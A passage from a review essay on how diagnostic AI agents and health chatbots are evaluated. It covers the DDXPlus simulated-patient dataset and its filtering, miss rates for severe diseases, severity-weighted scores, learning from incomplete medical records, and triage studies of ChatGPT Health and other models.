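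In most of these tests, the true disease was on the agent's final list for more than 99 per cent of patients, and with AARLC it was there for 99.97 per cent. A low DSHM shows that an agent dropped candidate diseases, which is different from missing the disease a patient has. If a patient has bronchitis and the agent lists only bronchitis, it has missed nothing, even if the reference also mentions an embolism. The defence that these agents have harmed nobody is therefore correct for the simulated patients.

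The reply is much weaker for real patients because it depends on the interview being conclusive. BED named the right disease 99.5 per cent of the time after five or six questions, having uncovered less than a fifth of each patient's positive findings. Doctors need a differential because real interviews generally don't settle the diagnosis so easily. When people with an embolism give much the same answers as people with bronchitis, an agent that lists only the likelier disease will leave out the disease that some of those patients have. DSHM can reveal this danger only if the reference differentials contain the right candidates.

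CASANDE's own figures are also hard to interpret. Its lists matched the references closely, with an F1 of 94 per cent, yet its DSHM was 20 points lower. One possible reason is that a small disagreement about a single disease can sharply lower a patient's score. If the only severe disease in the reference has a probability of 1.1 per cent and the agent gives it 0.9 per cent, the agent scores zero for that patient. Another possible reason is that the rule-in rate is undefined when the reference contains no severe disease, because the formula then divides by zero. If such patients counted as zero, even a perfect agent would score well below 100 per cent. The published definition does not specify how Fansi Tchango and colleagues handled them. Versions of CASANDE with very different rewards all scored between 73 and 75 per cent, which is consistent with such a limit but does not prove it.

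The paper plots the rule-in and rule-out rates over the course of the interview, but its results table gives only their harmonic mean. A reader of the table cannot tell how many of the missing 26 points come from dangerous candidates CASANDE dropped and how many from unnecessary ones it kept.

### The miss rate for each severe disease

The published scores do not include the miss rate for each severe disease, such as pulmonary embolism. Neither DSHM nor the score for including the true disease can replace these rates.

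The overall rate at which an agent includes the true disease in its list only loosely limits how often it misses a particular severe disease. CASANDE, trained on differentials, left the true disease off the list for about 320 of roughly 140,000 test patients, or 0.23 per cent. The dataset has 49 diseases, so an average one has about 2,900 test patients. The published figures are consistent with misses spread in proportion, which would give every disease a miss rate of 0.23 per cent, but also with all 320 falling on one severe disease of average frequency, which would give that disease a miss rate of 11 per cent.

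The same calculation gives about 110 misses for AARLC trained on differentials, a third of CASANDE's number. CASANDE has the better DSHM and, unlike AARLC, was designed to take special care over severe diseases, yet it left the true disease off its list more often. AARLC's lists may have been longer, which would help it include the true disease but lower its F1. Without separate figures for each disease, we cannot tell whether CASANDE's additional misses were mild diseases such as colds or severe ones such as emboli.

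Developers could calculate these miss rates from test runs they have already done, because DDXPlus records each patient's true disease and gives every disease a severity level. They would also need to publish the number of patients behind each rate. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic program for clinics with few resources and does separate its results by severity. The program's first choice was right less often for critical conditions, but the correct diagnosis was among its top three in all 10 critical cases. A program whose top three left out the correct diagnosis in a quarter of such cases would still score 10 out of 10 about one time in 18. To be 95 per cent confident that a miss rate is below 1 per cent, a developer needs about 300 patients with the disease and no misses.

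### Credit for near misses

Since 2025 researchers have proposed scores that treat some errors as worse than others, though not always because they are more dangerous. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives credit for diagnoses that are close to the right one in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. ICD-10 is a tree with four levels, from broad chapters such as respiratory diseases to specific subcategories. The method expands the agent's and the reference sets of diagnoses by adding every category above each disease, then calculates precision, recall and F1 on the expanded sets. Before this step, a language model matches the agent's wording to ICD-10 codes. It chose the same code as clinicians for 93 per cent of 101 diagnoses.

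Lim and colleagues tested 22 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 730 DDXPlus patients. Each model read every patient's case and listed five diagnoses. MediPhi, a small Microsoft model adapted for medicine, ranked 20th by how often its list included the true disease but second by the new score.

In one of their cases, a 48-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis had bronchiectasis, a lasting widening of the airways. GPT-4o listed bronchiectasis and scored 0.21, while MediPhi left it out and scored 0.57. Lim and colleagues defend this result because MediPhi's list was more coherent as a whole. Their defense has some merit, since MediPhi's list included tuberculosis and lung cancer, two severe candidates from the reference that GPT-4o had left out. But the two scores alone don't show that MediPhi missed the disease the patient had.

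The H-DDx score does not weight diagnoses by severity. ICD-10 puts angina and heart attacks in the same section of the same chapter. If the reference contains only a heart attack and the agent lists only angina, the two diagnoses share two of three levels and the agent scores 0.67. The reverse mistake also scores 0.67. The first mistake could kill the patient, while the second would probably lead to an unnecessary blood test. An agent that lists bronchitis for an embolism scores zero, but only because ICD-10 puts embolisms in a different chapter, with diseases of the circulation.

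### Scores that weight severity

A more direct method is to weight each kind of error by how serious it is. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) does this with weighted accuracy, using syphilis tests as its example. It counts a missed infection as 30 times as serious as an unnecessary treatment, within a plausible range of 10 to 100. By the threshold formula, a ratio of 30 means that a disease is worth pursuing when its probability is above about 3.2 per cent.

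Applying the same ratio to the 10,000 patients above changes which agent scores best. If the agent that missed 40 of the 100 severe cases also gave ten false alarms, its weighted accuracy is (30 × 60 + 9,890) / (30 × 100 + 9,900), or 90.6 per cent. An agent that missed no severe cases but gave 200 false alarms would have a weighted accuracy of 98.4 per cent, though its ordinary accuracy would be only 98.0 per cent.

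The result depends on the ratio of the weights, which researchers do not always derive from harm to patients. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) gives a mild harm a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24. It uses these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, which helps in comparing models but gives little evidence of how much worse a severe harm is. It also scores the actions a model recommends rather than its differential diagnosis. This has an advantage for safety, because a model loses marks for failing to recommend an essential test even if it lists the disease.

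*ClinDEF* (2025) includes diseases no doctor should overlook in its marking scheme. A differential earns all ten points only if it has at least three reasonable diagnoses, includes conditions that are "highly lethal but treatable", such as pulmonary embolism, and gives evidence for or against each. The scheme is less clear about omissions. A list of two diseases without a critical one earns six points, but a list that misses a "red flag" disease that must be ruled out earns fewer than three. The same list could fit both descriptions, so a marker would have to decide how serious the omission was.

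A severity-weighted score can also mostly reward getting common diseases right. *MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on simulated online consultations and used such a score to grade their ranked lists of diagnoses. Its weights combine severity with how often a disease occurs among patients with the same symptoms. The diagnoses with the most weight are mainly common ones, though a rare disease can move up if it is life-threatening. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 0.82, but the score does not separate what it lost on dangerous diseases from what it lost on common ones.

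In *Beyond Information Seeking*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to reporting the missing number. They trained a small language model to question simulated patients who had one of nine overlapping diseases from DDXPlus. During training, the penalty for a wrong diagnosis ranged from 1 for patients with the mildest disease to 3 for those with the most severe, and the model learned to ask the question that would most reduce the expected penalty. They compared it with a model trained to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible.

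The measure is the share of severely ill patients who received the wrong final diagnosis. Averaged over three training runs, this share fell from 6.5 to 4.6 per cent, or from about 43 to 30 of 667 patients. Accuracy rose from 91.2 to 93.2 per cent. In one run, the fall in wrong diagnoses among these patients was small enough to be due to chance.

In two smaller comparisons, the more accurate model also missed more severely ill patients. When each model could ask only one question, the severity-trained model correctly diagnosed 15 more of the 1,000 patients but missed ten more of the severely ill. A third model, trained to treat all errors as equal, was slightly more accurate than the one trained to reduce uncertainty (91.3 against 91.1 per cent) but missed 46 severely ill patients rather than 43. These differences are small, come from single training runs and could be noise. But two-thirds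 of the test patients were severely ill, which ties accuracy closely to severe misses. The link could be much weaker where only one patient in a hundred is severely ill.

A maximum penalty of 3 is also low. Suppose only the mildest and the most severe diseases remain possible, and the severe one has probability *p*. Naming the mild disease then has an expected penalty of 3*p*. The interview stops once the best diagnosis has an expected penalty of 0.2 or less, so the agent can name the mild disease when the probability of the severe one is as high as 6.7 per cent. Under the emergency guideline for embolism, testing stops at 2 per cent.

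Li, Chen and colleagues report one miss rate for all the severe diseases together. If 20 of the 667 patients had the same disease and the agent missed half of them, those ten misses would add only 1.5 percentage points to the combined rate.

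## Whether simulated patients can stand in for real ones

Even a separate miss rate for every severe disease would describe only the patients in the test. Many of the scores above come from DDXPlus, whose patients are simulated. Those scores apply to a clinic only if the simulated patients resemble real ones and their reference differentials are right. Fansi Tchango and colleagues describe the dataset's construction in enough detail for readers to examine both assumptions.

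### How DDXPlus makes a patient

The process starts from a database belonging to Dialogue Health Technologies, a telemedicine company. The database draws on more than 20,000 medical papers and covers 440 diseases and 802 findings. It records how common each disease is and how strongly each finding points to it, by age, sex and region. Doctors reviewed the entries and made sure they included unusual presentations. DDXPlus uses only 49 of the diseases and 223 of the findings.

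The program creates each patient by drawing an age and a sex from census figures for New York State, and it gives one patient in four a recent trip to a random region of the world. It then draws one of 49 diseases, including Ebola, roughly in proportion to the number of new cases per person per year. With the real rates, colds, viral sore throats and anaemia would have made up more than half of the dataset, and the rarest diseases would hardly have appeared. Fansi Tchango and colleagues therefore lowered every rate above 100 per cent to 100 and raised every rate below 10 per cent to 10. As a result, for a patient of a given age, sex and travel history, a cold is at most ten times as likely as the rarest disease the patient could have.

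This adjustment helps training, because an agent cannot learn to recognise a disease it almost never sees. It also makes the agent greatly overestimate how common rare diseases are, which leads to false alarms rather than misses. The danger comes when a developer corrects the probabilities for a real clinic. Suppose a severe disease affects 2 per cent of the simulated patients but 0.1 per cent of the clinic's. By Bayes' rule, a patient to whom the agent assigns a probability of 10 per cent would have a risk of about 0.5 per cent at the clinic. With a cut-off of 1 per cent, the agent would keep the disease under consideration before the correction but rule it out afterwards, so a miss rate measured before the correction would no longer apply.

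The program then draws each of the patient's findings separately, apart from linked ones such as the details of a pain, because the database lacks figures on which findings occur together. Suppose that each of three typical symptoms occurs in 60 per cent of patients with an embolism. If the symptoms are independent, about 6 per cent of these patients (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) have none of them. But a large clot might cause all three and a small one none. In the extreme case, 40 per cent of patients would have no typical symptom. Drawing findings separately can therefore make the patients who are easiest to miss much too rare. The average DDXPlus patient has ten symptoms and three or four past illnesses or risk factors, so an agent has many findings to discover.

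### Reference answers from the same database

Dialogue also built the commercial diagnosis program that generated the reference differentials, using the same database. Fansi Tchango and colleagues give the program all the patient's symptoms, past illnesses and risk factors at once, so that it cannot miss one by failing to ask about it. They answer "no" to any further question.

The shared database makes the test circular. If the database records sharp pain in 60 per cent of patients with an embolism, but the true figure is 30 per cent, then too many simulated patients will report the pain, and the diagnosis program will give it the wrong weight. An agent that learns the same mistake will score well. Agreement between the agent and the reference shows that the agent has learned the database, which is useful only as far as the database is correct.

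The diagnosis program's developers tested it on real patients in an acute primary care setting and compared its differentials with those of clinicians who had not seen the answers it collected. The DDXPlus paper describes this comparison but does not give the results. Fansi Tchango and colleagues calculate CASANDE's severity reward from the reference differential, so any severe disease that the program wrongly omits becomes one that CASANDE is supposed to exclude.

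### The discarded patients

Fansi Tchango and colleagues also discarded simulated patients if the diagnosis program did not list the disease that the simulation had given them, or if it was still asking questions after 30 turns. They explain that the program is imperfect and that some patients had too few findings to point to their disease. This step matters most for safety because those are the patients an agent is most likely to miss.

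Suppose the simulation makes 1,000 patients with an embolism, 30 of whom report only a cough and tiredness. Another 570 patients, with other diseases, give the same answers. Someone with these answers has a 5 per cent chance of an embolism, which is above the 2 per cent at which doctors stop testing under the emergency guideline. If the diagnosis program never lists an embolism for a cough and tiredness, all 30 patients are removed from the dataset. The only patients with these answers left for the agent to train on are the 570 without an embolism, so it learns to rule out the disease in anyone who gives them.

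The remaining 970 patients with an embolism go into the training, validation and test sets, with about 97 in the test set. If the agent catches all 97, its measured miss rate is zero, although it would miss 3 per cent of the emboli that the simulation produced. In general, if the filter removes a share *q* of the patients with a disease, and the agent misses a share *m* of those who remain and *m′* of those removed, its miss rate on all of them is

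(1 − *q*)*m* + *qm′*.

The test measures only *m*. Fansi Tchango and colleagues do not report *q*, and nobody can calculate *m′* without the discarded patients.

A held-out test set cannot reveal the kinds of patients missing from the data, because the researchers discarded patients before dividing the data into training, validation and test sets. The three sets are also nearly identical in other ways. Each contains the 49 diseases in the same proportions, and the average patient has 13.5 findings in the training set, 13.8 in the validation set and 13.7 in the test set. Generating ten times as many patients by the same process would leave the same kinds of patients missing.

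Discarding these patients from the training set made sense because their reference differentials lacked the true disease, so an agent trained to copy them would have learned to leave it out. That reason does not apply to testing, since calculating a miss rate requires only the true disease and the agent's list. The researchers could have kept the discarded patients as a separate test set and reported how often the agent listed the true disease. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the process because the database and the diagnosis program are proprietary. Even a test on the discarded patients would leave out any presentation missing from the database.

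### The same agent in two clinics

The mix of diseases in a dataset also affects how safe a negative result looks. Suppose an agent keeps a severe disease on its list for 95 per cent of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and removes it for 90 per cent of those who do not (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 10 per cent have the disease, the agent removes it for five of the 100 who have it and 810 of the 900 who do not. Five of the 815 patients it clears therefore have the disease, a remaining risk of 0.6 per cent.

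Among 1,000 emergency department patients, 30 per cent of whom have the disease, the agent wrongly rules it out for 15 of the 300 who have it and correctly rules it out for 630 of the 700 who don't. A patient for whom the agent rules out the disease therefore still has a 15 in 645, or 2.3 per cent, risk of having it. The agent misses 5 per cent of cases in both the emergency department and the clinic, but a doctor who accepts a remaining risk of up to 2 per cent could rely on it only in the clinic.

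DDXPlus has 49 diseases, so an average one affects about 2 per cent of the patients. At that rate the remaining risk would be 0.1 per cent, about a twentieth of the risk in the emergency department. A developer can recalculate this figure for any setting only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may not, because patients who go to an emergency department could be sicker and have clearer symptoms than those who see a family doctor.

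### How many patients a safety claim needs

Suppose an agent misses 1 per cent of patients with a disease. The chance that it catches all of *n* such patients is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. A developer therefore needs about 300 patients with the disease and no misses to claim a miss rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With one miss, the developer needs 473. To show a miss rate below 0.1 per cent, the developer needs about 3,000 patients and no misses.

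All 300 patients must have the same disease. If one visitor in 100 has it, a clinic would have to test the agent on about 30,000 people to find them, and then confirm each person's diagnosis. To be 95 per cent confident about ten severe diseases together, a developer could test each at a stricter level, which takes about 530 patients per disease instead of 300, with no misses.

Simulation removes this difficulty. The DDXPlus test set has about 134,500 patients, an average of 2,700 per disease, so if an agent caught all 2,700 patients with a disease, we could put its miss rate below about 0.11 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the test patients are a random sample of the patients to whom the result is applied, and they are a random sample of what the simulation produces after the filter. If 2 per cent of real patients with the disease have symptoms that the simulation never produces,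 and the agent misses half of them, its real miss rate is at least 1 per cent, however many simulated patients it catches. Fansi Tchango and colleagues warn against deploying an agent trained on DDXPlus without rigorous tests and a check that it covers the population it will serve.

### Real records lack the answers to questions nobody asked

Medical records come from real patients, but they cover only what somebody asked about or measured, and the agent may ask about something else. Fansi Tchango and colleagues decided against MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records, because such records often lack symptoms. Datasets built from online consultations have a similar fault, because a patient may or may not have had a symptom that nobody mentioned.

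Using only complete records leaves too few patients. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of complete records shrinks exponentially with the number of findings. If each of 20 findings is missing from 30 per cent of records, independently of the others, only 0.08 per cent of records are complete. If each of the 223 findings in DDXPlus were missing from just 1 per cent of records, again independently, only 11 per cent of records would be complete.

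Active feature acquisition is the general name for research on programs that choose what to find out next. In *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023), the aim is to estimate from existing records how many wrong diagnoses such a program would make if it chose the questions. The paper tests three common shortcuts:

- Filling each gap with the average answer hides which patients would have said yes.
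- Blocking every question without a recorded answer forces the agent into interviews that it would not conduct with a real patient.
- Using only complete records favours the patients whom doctors investigated most thoroughly.

In simulations where the researchers knew the correct result, all three shortcuts gave wrong estimates, and adding records did not fix them.

A better method gives more weight to the kinds of patients whose answers are often missing. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have an embolism, and doctors asked breathless patients about recent operations much more often than they asked the others. The agent's policy is always to ask about operations.

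| | Patients | Asked about operations | Missed by the agent among those asked | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless | 500 | 400 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Not breathless | 500 | 100 | 20 | 5 |

Among the patients with a recorded answer, the agent's miss rate is 28 in 500, or 5.6 per cent. But each breathless patient in that group represents 1.25 patients, and each of the others represents five. Weighting the 8 misses among breathless patients and the 20 among the others gives 8 × 1.25 + 20 × 5, or 110 in 1,000, so the agent's true miss rate is 11 per cent, about twice the unweighted rate.

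The older form of this method uses only complete records. Von Kleist and colleagues developed a version that uses any record containing answers to all the questions the agent chose to ask. The agent questions the recorded patient, the program blocks questions whose answers are missing from the record, and weights correct for the blocking. A record with ten findings allows nearly ten million sequences of questions. When an agent requested each costly finding 10 per cent of the time, this version came close to the right answer with far fewer records than the older form. It had almost no advantage when an agent requested each one 90 per cent of the time. CASANDE asks about fewer than a tenth of its possible findings, so it could benefit, but each usable record would still need answers to all of the 20 or so questions CASANDE asks.

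### What these methods assume

The weights are correct only under assumptions that a developer has to defend. One is that asking a question or running a test does not change the patient. This is usually reasonable for questions, but less so for invasive tests. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of heart imaging that can cause bleeding or infection.

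Another assumption is that doctors chose their questions using only information in the record. Suppose a doctor asks about past operations because the patient looks grey and frightened, but writes down only "cough". Patients with a recorded answer about operations are then sicker than others whose records are otherwise the same, and no weight calculated from the record can correct for that. Von Kleist and colleagues describe methods that work if only one of these two assumptions fails. If both fail, the records cannot in general determine how the agent would have performed.

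For every kind of patient, the records must also include some whom doctors asked the questions that the agent would ask. In the example, if doctors had never asked patients without breathlessness about operations, no record could represent those 500 patients. This condition is hardest to meet for severe diseases, because doctors tend to save the relevant questions and tests for patients they are already worried about.

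The methods also assume that the recorded diagnosis is right. If a doctor sent a patient with an embolism home with "bronchitis" and nobody corrected the record, an agent that says bronchitis is marked correct. Real records can therefore hide patients whose diagnosis doctors missed, much as the DDXPlus filter hides those whose diagnosis the program missed. Following patients for some weeks after the visit would reveal many of these errors, but that requires data beyond the record of the visit.

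Gaps also distort what an agent learns. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi, 2026) explains why rarely recorded tests look less informative than they are. Suppose the records contain so few results of a test that a positive one could mean either a 95 or a 55 per cent chance of disease. Averaging these gives 75 per cent, which has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.56. The two possible chances have entropies of 0.20 and 0.69, which average 0.44. The extra 0.12 comes from the shortage of records, but it lowers the test's score in a program that rewards certainty. Kobayashi and colleagues removed this excess from their estimates, which made the estimates more accurate on both artificial and real data.

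Rezvan and colleagues found a related problem with questions that are useful only because of what the agent asks next. In one of their puzzles, the agent can ask an opening question that reveals nothing about the answer but shows which of two further questions will settle it, or it can use a shortcut that is right 75 per cent of the time. With complete records, the two-question route is always right. If a share *p* of the follow-up answers is missing, an agent that ignores the gaps values that route at 1 − *p*/2, so it prefers the shortcut once more than half are missing. Unlimited data would not correct this. An agent trained on patchy records could similarly learn to skip a question about travel or surgery that would have helped it identify a severe disease.

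A program that fills in plausible answers restored much of the lost performance in many of their experiments. However, their proofs assume that answers are missing purely by chance, which doctors' choices make unlikely. *Learning-To-Measure* (Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one model on many different tasks so that it can work directly with incomplete records. None of this work tests the safety of a diagnostic interview. For static findings, the only real data von Kleist and colleagues used were about credit and income, and the researchers removed answers artificially. The first shared benchmark for comparing such agents, *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues), appeared only in 2025.

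### Patients with more than one disease

Newer simulations correct some of the faults in DDXPlus, such as giving every patient exactly one disease. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) created patients with one to four diseases by merging the findings of several DDXPlus patients. They also gave each patient one or two unrelated complaints, at rates taken from a survey of the general population. They built a second group of patients from ePOCT+, a set of decision rules for sick children, and used 36,779 real records to estimate which of the children's diseases occur together.

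Six recent language models questioned the patients for up to 20 turns and then named every disease they thought was present. The table shows the percentage of DDXPlus patients for whom each model named exactly the right diseases. It also includes a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that used the full record.

| Diseases per patient | Statistical model, full record | Best language model, full record | Best language model, interview |
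|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | 76.5 | 27 |
| 2 | 91 | 23 | 9 |
| 3 | 79.5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 79 | 2.5 | 0 |

This score is strict, since one unnecessary disease on the list counts as a failure. The diseases the models leave out matter more for safety. In a separate experiment with two equally severe diseases per patient, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found the disease behind the opening complaint about twice as often as the other one. When Kesmen and colleagues made it continue for up to 20 questions, it still found an average of only 1.3 of the two diseases, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. An agent that behaved this way with a real patient could diagnose a cold but miss a blood clot.

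Kesmen and colleagues use the statistical model to show that the records contain enough information to identify the diseases. But the statistical model was trained on about 80,000 patients from the same simulation, so it had learned which findings the simulation attaches to each disease. The language models had to rely on general medical knowledge, so some of their errors may be disagreements with the simulation that a doctor would share. The drop in performance from full records to interviews is better evidence of a fault in questioning, because it compares the same models on the same patients.

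CLIMB reuses the DDXPlus patients, so it also lacks those whom the DDXPlus filter removed, which is the main gap in DDXPlus. It then adds its own filter, which keeps a patient only if each disease has at least one finding that none of the patient's other diseases explains. A patient with both pneumonia and an embolism cannot appear if the only sign of the embolism is breathlessness, which pneumonia could also cause. For the DDXPlus group, a language model estimated how often diseases occur together, and clinicians checked the list of impossible pairs.

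The 800 DDXPlus patients in CLIMB have 2,000 diseases between them, an average of about 43 patients for each of the 47 different diseases. Catching all 43 patients with a disease would show only that an agent's miss rate for that disease is below about 7 per cent. Kesmen and colleagues say that good results on CLIMB are not evidence of clinical safety.

The choice of opening complaint makes the main DDXPlus test easier. When a patient has several diseases, CLIMB takes the complaint from the most severe one, and GPT-5.6 is best at finding the disease behind the opening complaint. A real patient with a cold and a blood clot may come in about the cold. Starting the same interviews with a complaint from the mildest disease would measure how often an agent finds a severe disease that the patient did not come in about.

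## What tests with clinicians, vignettes and the public have found

Researchers have also tested how people answer questions about their health and whether anyone acts properly on the result, but mostly with general chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than agents trained by reinforcement learning to question patients. A chatbot's error rate is a poor guide to that of an agent like CASANDE, which is not a language model. But the chatbot studies do show how people describe their symptoms, what they do with advice, and how much a test's format can change its result.

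### One doctor and twenty interviews

Fansi Tchango and colleagues asked the doctor who had advised them on developing CASANDE to assess its interviews with 20 simulated patients, picked at random from the test set. He wrote six statements and rated his agreement with each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| The information is useful for continuing the assessment | 4.50 |
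| The agent asks enough questions for a differential | 4.35 |
| The questions allow me to establish a differential | 4.20 |
| The questions are relevant | 3.90 |
| The questions are similar to mine | 3.50 |
| The order of the questions seems logical | 3.25 |

He agreed that the agent had asked enough questions in 17 of the 20 interviews and was neutral about the other three. He was least satisfied with the order of the questions. One interview began with a 45-year-old woman's black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. CASANDE asked eight questions about pain and swelling before it asked whether she took blood thinners, and it did not ask about dizziness until the nineteenth turn. The doctor still rated the order of that interview 4 out of 5, commenting that order matters less in practice because doctors rearrange the findings in the patient's chart afterwards. That is true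 if the agent finishes the interview, but an agent that stopped after eight questions would have learned nothing more about the possible bleeding.

He declined to give a definite judgement on the predicted diseases because he considers far more than CASANDE's 49, and he said it would be impractical to relearn how to assess patients with so few in mind. He therefore rated the questions as if the agent had learned most diseases. He also wrote that he would naturally explore more diseases at the start and collect more negative answers. Negative answers can justify ruling out a severe disease, so his high score for "enough questions" does not mean he endorsed what the agent ruled out.

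Twenty interviews are also too few to reveal rare misses. CASANDE left the true disease off its list for about one test patient in 430, so a sample of 20 would probably contain no such case. The patients were simulated, so they could not be followed up. The dataset records each patient's true disease, but none of the six statements is about it. Fansi Tchango and colleagues acknowledge that doctors from outside the project also need to judge the agent.

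### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions from the public, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 vignettes, or short descriptions of invented patients, with two versions of each of 30 cases. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as laboratory results. They ran each vignette under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether something made care hard to reach.

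Three doctors had decided how urgent each vignette was. They accepted only one urgency level for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half. The table gives the results, as percentages, for the vignettes with one accepted level.

| Right advice | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35 | – | 65 |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93 | 6 | 1 |
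| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 77 | 1 | 22 |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48 | 52 | – |

The 52 per cent figure, which drew the most attention, comes from only two cases: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The tool under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 answers on these cases, and 28 of the 33 were for asthma. In all 33, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

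The tool had often identified the danger. It named "early or mild" ketoacidosis but treated the patient's alertness and ability to sip fluids as reassuring signs. It told the asthma patient that the attack did not look immediately life-threatening because the patient could still speak in full sentences. An agent can therefore keep a severe disease on its list and still recommend care that is not urgent enough. A score that checks only whether the list includes the true disease would count these answers as successes.

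The tool did much better with textbook emergencies. Later that month, Ramaswamy and colleagues added cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection, and the tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Including these answers lowers the under-triage rate from 52 to 17 per cent. Both percentages depend on which cases the researchers chose to write, so neither is an estimate of how often the tool fails in real emergencies.

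Many of the other severe diseases were among the borderline vignettes. For possible appendicitis, stomach bleeding or a clot in the leg, the doctors accepted either the emergency department or an appointment within 48 hours. More than 99 per cent of the tool's answers to such cases fell within that range, but this does not show how many of these patients it would have sent to hospital.

Remarks from family or friends who played down the symptoms also affected the tool's advice in the borderline vignettes. The advice differed from that given for the plain version of the case in 13 per cent of answers with such a remark and 3 per cent without one. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 36.6. It is larger than the fourfold rise in the percentages partly because the statistical model allows for differences between cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that most changes were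 towards less urgent care, but this was true of only 21 of 40, and nearly all the answers stayed within the range the doctors accepted. In the vignettes with one right answer, the remarks had no detectable effect on under-triage.

An irrelevant finding could stop a safety message from appearing. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to people at risk of suicide. For one patient who had thought of a method, the banner appeared all 16 times when the vignette gave only symptoms, and never when it also included normal laboratory results. Across 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared at least once in only four.

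The tool's confidence did not help identify its mistakes either. It averaged 79 per cent for correct answers and 76 per cent for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers compared answers within the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about 96 per cent of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high, including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. A doctor or patient who checks only the uncertain answers would miss such errors.

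### Whether the chatbot could ask a question

Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask for clarification. According to Medical Economics, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. Digital Health Insights reports that the researchers acknowledged this but pointed out that their vignettes were standardised and clearly written.

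The journal's reviewers had raised similar concerns before publication. One said the prompts were unlike what a patient would write and suggested letting the tool answer freely. The same reviewer later noted that most of the 16 variations hardly changed the answers, so the study had not really run 960 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that complete and orderly information is the best case, so the tool was unlikely to do better with real users. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because the tool under-triaged ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 answers when it had laboratory results and in none of 16 when it had only the symptoms.

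Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other recent models on the same 60 vignettes. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia. They kept the medical facts the same and changed the wording of the message, the form of the answer, or both. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four vignettes on which the 52 per cent figure is based, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis.

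| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Under-triaged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | one letter, with explanation | 17 |
| Original | free text | 35 |
| As a patient might write it | free text | 50 |
| As a patient might write it | one letter only | 21 |

The models appeared most dangerous when they answered in their own words, partly because of how the answers were scored. The four-letter scale has no level for seeing a doctor the same day, and every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was placed in the level for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours. Fraile Navarro and colleagues read these answers and found that they recommended same-day care, usually with instructions on when to go straight to hospital. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the results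 were high or the patient couldn't check.

A doctor who reviewed a sample of 23 free-text answers rated 20 as safe. The doctor also disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department immediately. If the doctor is right, much of the under-triage reported in the original study reflects a disagreement between clinicians about that case. But one doctor's opinion of a small sample is not enough to settle this, and the three doctors in the original study had agreed closely with one another.

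The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had concluded from that experiment that natural messages restore the models' performance, but they withdrew the claim after the larger study. Their design also cannot show how much of a difference between formats comes from the advice itself and how much from the scoring, because each format produced a new answer.

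Neither study tested OpenAI's objection. In the free-text answers, 60 per cent of the advice depended on information the models did not have, and 37 per cent of the answers included a direct question to the patient, but nobody replied. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test in which the models' questions receive scripted answers, which they describe as the most important missing experiment in this research. Even then, advice such as "go to hospital if your ketones are high" protects only a patient who owns a test, uses it correctly and acts on the result.

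### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one of ten medical situations. Each participant had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants with a model could exchange as many messages with it as they liked, so they could answer follow-up questions.

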